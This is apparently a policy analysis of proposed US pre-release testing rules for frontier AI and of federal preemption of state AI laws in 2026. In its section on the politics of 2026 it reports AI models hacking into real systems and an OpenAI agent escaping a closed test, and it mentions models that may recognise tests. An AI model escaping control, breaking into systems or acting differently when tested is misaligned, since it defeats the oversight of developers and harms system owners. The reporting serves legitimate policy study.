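OpenAI's testing time fell from six months to a few days, which is a good argument for a legal minimum. People involved told the Financial Times that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors and that testing had become less thorough. In OpenAI's defence, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a growing set of automated tests, which can do more in less time. But a company that still wants slow expert reviews will lose customers to rivals that skip them, unless the law makes every company wait.

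The argument about China is that an American law does not bind Chinese developers. In a September post that Solender links to, President Trump wrote that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. But China has shown some interest in safety. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

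A testing requirement would reduce the United States' lead less if companies could build their next model while evaluators test the current one. Suppose American developers are 180 days ahead and each new model takes 90 days to test. If development continues during testing, every release comes 90 days late, but the delays do not accumulate, and the lead never falls below 90 days. If a company must finish testing each model before starting the next, testing four models adds 360 days of delay and the lead is gone.

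A release condition normally causes the first kind of delay. It may also slow foreign competitors, because they cannot distil a model they cannot use. Restrictions on internal use burden companies more, since companies now use their models to develop new ones. Anthropic plans to try a two-week wait before using frontier models to train future ones, according to CyberScoop.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait of 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before a developer can use a model internally. The wait would start when the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early. The hash and the emergency exception would also work well in a release condition. The hash would stop a company from testing one version and releasing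 another, and the exception would let it release an urgent repair.

### Liability after harm is enough

The best reason to rely on lawsuits is that a company knows its own model better than any official does. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works well in that situation, and that it costs little when nothing goes wrong. But he also argued that rules set in advance work better when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or might escape a lawsuit. Frontier developers could not pay for the worst harms their models might cause.

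Suppose a company worth $100 billion could buy a safeguard for $300 million. The safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The reductions in expected loss are:

- for the public, 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million
- for the company, 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million.

Society would gain more from the safeguard than it costs, but the company would have to spend $300 million to save itself $50 million, even if the victims were certain to win in court. Higher damages would not help, because the company could not pay those either.

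A shared fund would help somewhat. Owners of American nuclear power plants buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund after an accident too large for that insurance to cover. If AI developers could pay $400 billion between them, the saving from the safeguard would rise to $200 million, which is still less than the safeguard costs. Most of that saving would go to the other contributors, so each company would have less reason to be careful than if it kept the full $200 million.

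Supporters of liability can reply that executives don't want to cause a catastrophe, regardless of what their company would have to pay. That is surely true of nearly all of them, but it is also true of people who run airlines and nuclear plants, and both industries must still have government approval as well as insurance.

Liability is still the better tool for harms that a developer can afford to compensate. If a model's mistake costs a customer $5 million, the customer can sue for compensation without delaying any model's release. Drafters should therefore limit the release condition to catastrophic harms and leave the rest to the courts.

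### Officials will misuse the power, or companies will capture it

A regulator that can block a model can also punish a company for its politics or protect a favoured competitor. The secrecy around the 2026 export controls makes this a practical concern. The opposite danger is capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees by approving everything or by setting rules that only the largest can afford to follow.

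Small companies have reason to worry about fixed costs. If the required tests cost $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.025% of its revenue, while a laboratory with $30 million would pay about 17%. Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, warned in September that regulation should not "lock in monopolies". Charging for government tests in proportion to revenue would reduce large companies' advantage, though taxpayers might have to cover part of the cost.

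Leaving the decision to companies does not remove the conflict of interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which asks whether the industry should regulate itself, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. That is a good reason not to let his company write the rules, even if he was sincere.

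The objection is strongest when officials have this power without a published standard. If the law sets a numerical danger threshold, an official who blocks a model below it has plainly broken the law, and so has one who approves a friend's model above it. Published reasons and the 14-day limit on halts without a judge's approval would add more checks. But a threshold would sometimes let a dangerous model through, because the published test may not measure a new danger.

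### A ban on release restrains speech

A prior restraint is a government action that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, although the government said publication would harm national security. Opponents can argue that a model is code that produces text, so requiring permission to release it is like requiring a licence to publish a book.

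No court appears to have ruled on a release condition for an AI model. The closest decisions concern computer code and a chatbot's output:

- In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one, so it is not binding.
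- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at what it expressed.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

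*Corley* supports a rule about models that can break into computers, since the danger comes from what the software does. A rule about instructions for a biological weapon is harder to defend because the danger comes from what the words tell the reader, so a court might require the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a narrower measure, such as a filter on certain answers, is enough.

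New York's June 2025 ban did not require developers to get anyone's permission, so it was not a licensing requirement for publishing, but an injunction enforcing it could still have been a prior restraint. A clause that requires a licence for each model is more open to that objection.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time, go to court to block a film, and bear the burden of proof. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) relaxed these requirements for permit rules that do not depend on what a speaker says, but such rules still need clear standards and court review.

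If *Freedman* applied, H.R. 9925 would be vulnerable to challenge, because its provisional orders can last 45 days with almost no access to a court. Drafters can't know which of the two cases a judge would follow, so they should meet the requirements of the stricter one. The free-speech objection is therefore a good reason to add deadlines and court review, but not to abandon testing before release.

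### What changed the politics in 2026

According to CSIS, in the spring the White House considered reviewing models before release because Anthropic's Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself.

That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked into real systems. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), only OpenAI's had escaped from a closed test. In the other cases, the model already had internet access, by design or by mistake. The public warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI employees followed in September.

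Some politicians and campaigners gave these events as reasons to act. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the agent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Schiff cited rogue agents and warnings from experts and executives. In a joint letter on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations based their call for binding standards on the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts. They also accused companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories included Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor.

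The incidents support a release condition less directly than these statements suggest, because OpenAI's agent escaped during a test and one of the two models involved had not been released. The incidents are better evidence for rules on testing and internal use.

Developers also changed their positions. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and Altman had rejected prior approval in 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents "should be required" before a company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledged that these would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation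 or nuclear power.

In 2024, Anthropic asked California to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of development. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, but CyberScoop reports that he was open to a law that blocked the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards existed. The draft bill Anthropic had circulated only weeks earlier was much more cautious, so legislators should judge the company by the text it supports.

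The role of public opinion is less certain. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. This support predated the incidents and had not been enough to get a strong bill through Congress. CyberScoop describes the November 2026 elections as partly a backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence, but voters who were angry about data centres did not necessarily want safety tests.

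The incidents and the employees' warnings probably got politicians' attention but won few votes in Congress. Solender found several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the employees spoke out, but the Senate talks stalled later that month. S. 2938 was a year old by then, so the incidents cannot explain why its sponsors wrote it. The elections may matter more. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a new Democratic majority.

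### Drafting changes that meet the objections

| Objection | Drafting change | What the change costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot prove safety | Forbid release when a test exceeds a danger threshold, and make evaluators check whether the model recognises tests | Some dangerous models will still pass |
| Waiting costs too much | Set a fixed deadline that starts when the developer files its full results and the model's hash | Evaluators may miss dangers that take longer to find |
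| China will catch up | Let the company keep developing new models during the wait | The company may use a dangerous model internally |
| Liability is enough | Apply the condition only to catastrophic harms, and leave smaller ones to lawsuits | Smaller harms get no check before release |
| Officials will abuse the power | Publish the threshold and the reasons for each decision, and require a judge's approval after 14 days | A new danger may not fit the published threshold |
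| Large companies will capture the regulator | Charge for government tests in proportion to revenue | Taxpayers may have to cover part of the cost |
| A ban restrains speech | Define the danger by what the model can do, and make the agency go to court quickly | Models that are dangerous only for the information they give are harder to cover |

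## Keeping a state clause alive under federal preemption

A state can redraft a release condition to meet every objection and still lose it, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law displacing state AI laws, but it had considered several proposals. State drafters need to know which kinds of clause those proposals would have displaced.

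### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when a federal statute lists the state laws it displaces. It is implied when the statute has no such list, but a court finds that Congress left no room for state rules, that nobody could obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Suppose a federal act required developers to release security fixes within 24 hours, while a state required them to wait 30 days before releasing any new version of a model. A developer could not obey both, so the state rule would be preempted.

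A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling. If Congress required 30 days of testing, California could still require 60 days as long as the federal requirement was a floor and not a ceiling.

An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not the President's instructions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not oblige Texas to set aside its own rules of criminal procedure. A President can tell federal lawyers to sue a state or tell agencies to use powers Congress has given them. Until a court or Congress acts, the state law remains enforceable.

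Opponents of state AI laws can also challenge them without relying on a federal statute. Courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as barring states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Developers can argue that because they make one model for the whole country, a California rule in effect also controls what they release in Texas.

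The argument that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The ban applied equally to in-state and out-of-state producers, and a release condition that treats local and out-of-state developers alike should usually survive for the same reason.

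### The attempts of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing."

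Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the compromise failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise failed.

Within months, Republicans were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final text left it out. President Trump had meanwhile declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recalls in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

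### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws without going through Congress. It created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome", according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI laws.

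The department missed its 90-day deadline to identify those laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The threat to the grants is also legally doubtful. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) those conditions must be clear to the states. When Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 to extend internet access, it included no condition about AI laws. But the threat can work even if it is unlawful, because a state that needs the money may drop a bill rather than spend two years in court.

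The Justice Department has joined at least one lawsuit against a state AI law. According to the tracker *AI State Legislation*, it intervened on April 24, 2026, with a complaint that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the law made companies liable for unequal outcomes between groups but exempted diversity programmes. The court suspended enforcement until it resolved the case.

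These details match Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced with a milder one. The case has little bearing on frontier laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they do not regulate outcomes for demographic groups. The government would need a different argument against them, probably one based on interstate commerce or free speech.

### What the proposals of 2026 would displace

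The White House followed the order with a legislative framework for Congress. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a 2026 framework that appears to be the same one. Under that framework, states could still enforce general laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection, govern their own use of AI, and decide where data centres go. A state release condition fits none of those categories.

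Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would limit state regulation of AI development while keeping some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The later proposals differ widely:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Three years after enactment |
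| H.R. 9925, July | New duties on developers concerning three listed subjects | None |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | State AI laws, with no published text to show which | Unknown |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Some state laws | Unknown |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | None that are stronger | Not applicable |

According to Stan, the Senate negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Anthropic conceded that the preemption wording in its draft was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

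Republican support for the first two bills in the table seems to have depended on preemption. Bullock writes that Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it before he persuaded Representative Trahan. Her revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte is no longer a sponsor. But Republican support does not always require preemption, since Representative Maloy, a Republican, backs the SAFE AI Act draft, which also keeps those laws in force.

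### How to read the two clauses

The June draft and H.R. 9925 are the best texts for testing a state clause, because both have full statutory wording.

Section 121 of the June House draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model meets the safety thresholds for deployment. A release condition is meant to control that decision. Another subsection preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, expressly including laws governing deployment itself.

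According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He considers it narrower than "relating to", which would preempt any law with a connection to AI. But he thinks it is broader than "expressly regulates", which appears in the federal law on spam email and preempts only laws that name the forbidden subject. He expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded.

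His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". California won the other case about pork sales, *Ross*. The difference was that in *Harris* Congress had passed a preemption clause.

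The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, takes another approach. Section 9 lists three covered subjects, each tied to catastrophic risk:

- what a developer discloses about its risks, tests and safety practices
- how outsiders assess, audit or certify the developer, including any approval it must obtain as a condition of release
- which safety incidents the developer reports to the government.

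States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on these subjects. They could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, govern their own agencies' use of AI, and apply general laws that do not target developers. The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments on the June draft, according to Capitol Releases.

The narrower clause is also permanent. Under the June draft, states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the freeze. The draft's audit rules would lapse on the same day, which would give Congress a reason to revisit both.

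### Three state rules under the two clauses

| State rule | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's deleted ban, re-enacted | Doubtful for a first release; probably survives for later conduct | Probably survives |
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework | Mostly falls for three years | Publication probably falls; the duty to comply may survive |
| A hospital must have a doctor review an AI model's advice | Survives | Survives |

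#### New York's ban

If New York re-enacted its ban on deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the state would point out that the ban applies to deployment, which the June draft's saving clause leaves to states. The developer would answer that the ban controls the decision before deployment, which the draft defines as part of development. It would add that a ban on release works as a command to developers, as California's sales ban did to slaughterhouses.

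Bullock's test is whether a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops models. A developer could often comply with New York's ban by adding filters or restricting access, without retraining the model. This helps the state, as does the saving clause, which names deployment. But the definition of development comes so close to covering a release decision that a cautious drafter should not count on winning.

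The ban would be safer from preemption when applied to conduct that clearly comes after deployment, such as continuing to offer a model after users have found a way around its filters.

H.R. 9925 leaves more room for the ban because the ban does not require developers to disclose anything, report incidents or submit to an outside assessment. A developer would have three main arguments against the ban.

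The exception that lets states regulate businesses that use AI applies only if the state law imposes no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". A developer could argue that this condition shows Congress meant to keep states out of release decisions altogether. The state could reply that the condition limits only the exception, and that a law outside the three covered subjects does not need an exception.

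Second, the list includes approval as a condition of release. That would preempt a state licensing requirement, but New York's ban did not require anyone's approval.

The third is implied preemption. The developer could argue that a state ban would upset the balance Congress struck by attaching deadlines and hearings to the bill's emergency orders. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal safety rules impliedly blocked a state lawsuit over a missing airbag, even though the statute's express clause did not. The state could answer that the bill makes emergency orders the exclusive route only for federal officials. It could also cite a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which says section 9 "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" and lists the same three subjects, which do not include emergency orders.

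New York has the better argument on all three, though the third is the closest. But the ban would lose many of the rules that support it. The state could no longer require developers to publish a safety protocol or report incidents, so the attorney general would depend on subpoenas, whistleblowers and federal reports. A duty to keep test records might survive if the developer did not have to show them to anyone.

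#### SB 53's framework duty

The June draft would suspend most of SB 53's framework duty, because the framework covers how a developer tests a model and decides whether to release it. Trahan's office says in an FAQ quoted by Roll Call that Congress would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, a softer term for preemption that the draft does not treat as different. SB 53's rules on reporting incidents after release might survive under the draft's wording, even if the sponsors did not intend that.

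Rules on internal use might survive too. For preemption purposes, the June draft defines "deploy" as making a model "available for use" and doesn't require the user to be outside the company. California could argue that a developer deploys a model when it gives the model to its own engineers, so the state may regulate the model from then on. A court might resist that reading because it would end "development" so early.

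SB 53's duty to publish a framework is plainly about disclosure under H.R. 9925, but the bill blocks only "new" obligations, without specifying what they must be new relative to. If "new" means adopted after the federal act, SB 53 would survive intact. If it means going beyond the federal duties, the parts of SB 53 that match those duties would survive. Neither reading fits very well with the Trahan office's summary, which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

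A court would probably prefer the second reading, because section 9 bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) is a precedent for letting states enforce matching duties. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed state claims that paralleled federal rules on medical devices, even though the statute barred requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new" or defining it.

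SB 53's duty to comply with the framework is separate from its duty to publish it, because following a safety plan is not disclosure. If the publication duty were preempted, California could try to keep the compliance duty by requiring developers to follow the framework they publish under federal law.

#### The hospital rule

Both clauses leave the use of AI to the states, so a state could still require a doctor to review an AI model's advice before a hospital discharged a patient. If the state also required developers to train medical models on data from a representative range of patients, that small change could bring the rule under the June draft because it would regulate development.

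That would not matter under H.R. 9925, because the rule is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The June draft covers every AI model and every kind of harm, so it would cover many laws unrelated to frontier safety. Bullock's examples include a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a chatbot law would be harder to preserve if it required changes to training or design. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questions where the line between development and deployment should fall.

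### Gaps between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones

H.R. 9925 sets no start date for section 9, so preemption would begin on enactment. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework. If section 9 displaced SB 53, California could not enforce the state law's framework duty during that period, and no federal duty would yet have replaced it.

The bill also blocks some state rules without putting a federal duty in their place. Its federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but section 9, the preemption clause, refers to "an AI model" with no size threshold. California's AB 1 would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. For example, California could not require the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, and the federal act would not require it either.

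A federal law could displace a state testing requirement before the federal requirement takes effect, or for developers and models the federal requirement doesn't cover. Congress could prevent both with one sentence: "This section displaces a state requirement only from the date on which a federal requirement on the same subject applies to the same developer and model."

### Did the threat of preemption weaken the state bills?

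The best evidence that the threat to broadband funding deterred state AI legislation comes from Virginia, where MultiState reports that it influenced lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, one Virginia bill, SB 384, began as a proposal to license independent verification organisations and ended as a study of the idea. Neither source links the funding threat to SB 384, but the timing is consistent with a link.

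Tech Policy Press found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, down from 39 a year earlier, and suggests that federal pressure may be part of the reason. But Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of the ten-state drop. Tech Policy Press also says the total number of new AI laws did not fall dramatically.

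The timing mostly suggests that something other than the threat of federal preemption weakened the frontier bills. California's legislature weakened SB 1047 and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, before Congress took up the moratorium. The next bills focused on transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Legislators removed the outside evaluator from SB 53 in the late summer of 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium and before the December order.

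New York is the hardest case to interpret. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, which may have strengthened her bargaining position because a law close to California's was less likely to be targeted. But she also faced industry lobbying and wanted uniform rules, and the bill had already lost its audit requirement in June. CSIS found that milder bills succeeded across the states, a pattern that would have favoured a framework duty over a ban even without the federal threat.

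Illinois then enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, while the order was in force and a federal freeze was under consideration. The threat of preemption probably discouraged undecided states and gave governors another argument for moderation, but California and New York would probably have dropped their bans without it.

### One national standard or fifty

Supporters of preemption say companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, makes this case for H.R. 9925. For frontier AI laws, the complaint was still mostly hypothetical in 2026, since only three states had them and the three were very similar.

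The complaint is stronger against release bans. Suppose ten states had bans, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless model. The chance that at least one would block it is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), and a developer that cannot separate its customers by state might then have to withhold the model everywhere. But if each state also had an independent 30% chance of stopping a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would stop it is about 97%. In practice the states would see much the same evidence, so both figures are too high, but adding regulators would still mean that more harmless models are blocked and fewer dangerous ones are missed.

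Bullock argues that the Commerce Department has far more capacity than any state to write technical rules and license auditors. This matters more to his case for a federal system than uniformity does. In Illinois, developers pay auditors whom the state does not license, and he expects those auditors to become lenient. He also points out that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework, because California cannot set a minimum quality for it.

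The case for state laws is that states had passed binding rules and Congress had not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock praises the draft's federal rules but agrees that it failed that test. He worries most about the state laws it would prevent between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous, and fears that the weak rules of 2026 could become permanent.

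Strong federal rules would be better than state ones, because a federal office could examine each model once for the whole country. That is a good reason to replace a state release condition with a federal one, but not with a duty to publish documents. Bullock would accept Congress displacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if it replaced each with its own. H.R. 9925 comes close to that, apart from its gaps, and by the same logic it should leave release bans to the states until Congress enacts one.

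### Drafting a state clause to survive

The features that make a release condition work well are also the easiest for Congress to displace. Outside tests, filed results and official approval all fall within H.R. 9925's covered subjects, while a bare ban probably does not. A state should therefore enact both, with the ban as a fallback in its own section. The fallback could read:

"A developer may not make or keep a frontier model available to any person in this state if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This section does not require a developer to disclose information, obtain approval or undergo an assessment by another person. This section remains in force even if federal law displaces any other section of this act."

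The words "or continue to do so" extend the clause to conduct after deployment, which even the June draft would leave to the states. The words "in this state" help defend the law against a claim that it regulates commerce elsewhere, though a company may still choose to withhold the model nationally.

The act should also provide that a preempted section is suspended rather than repealed, and applies again as soon as federal law allows. The state's testing rules would then return without a new vote after a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft.
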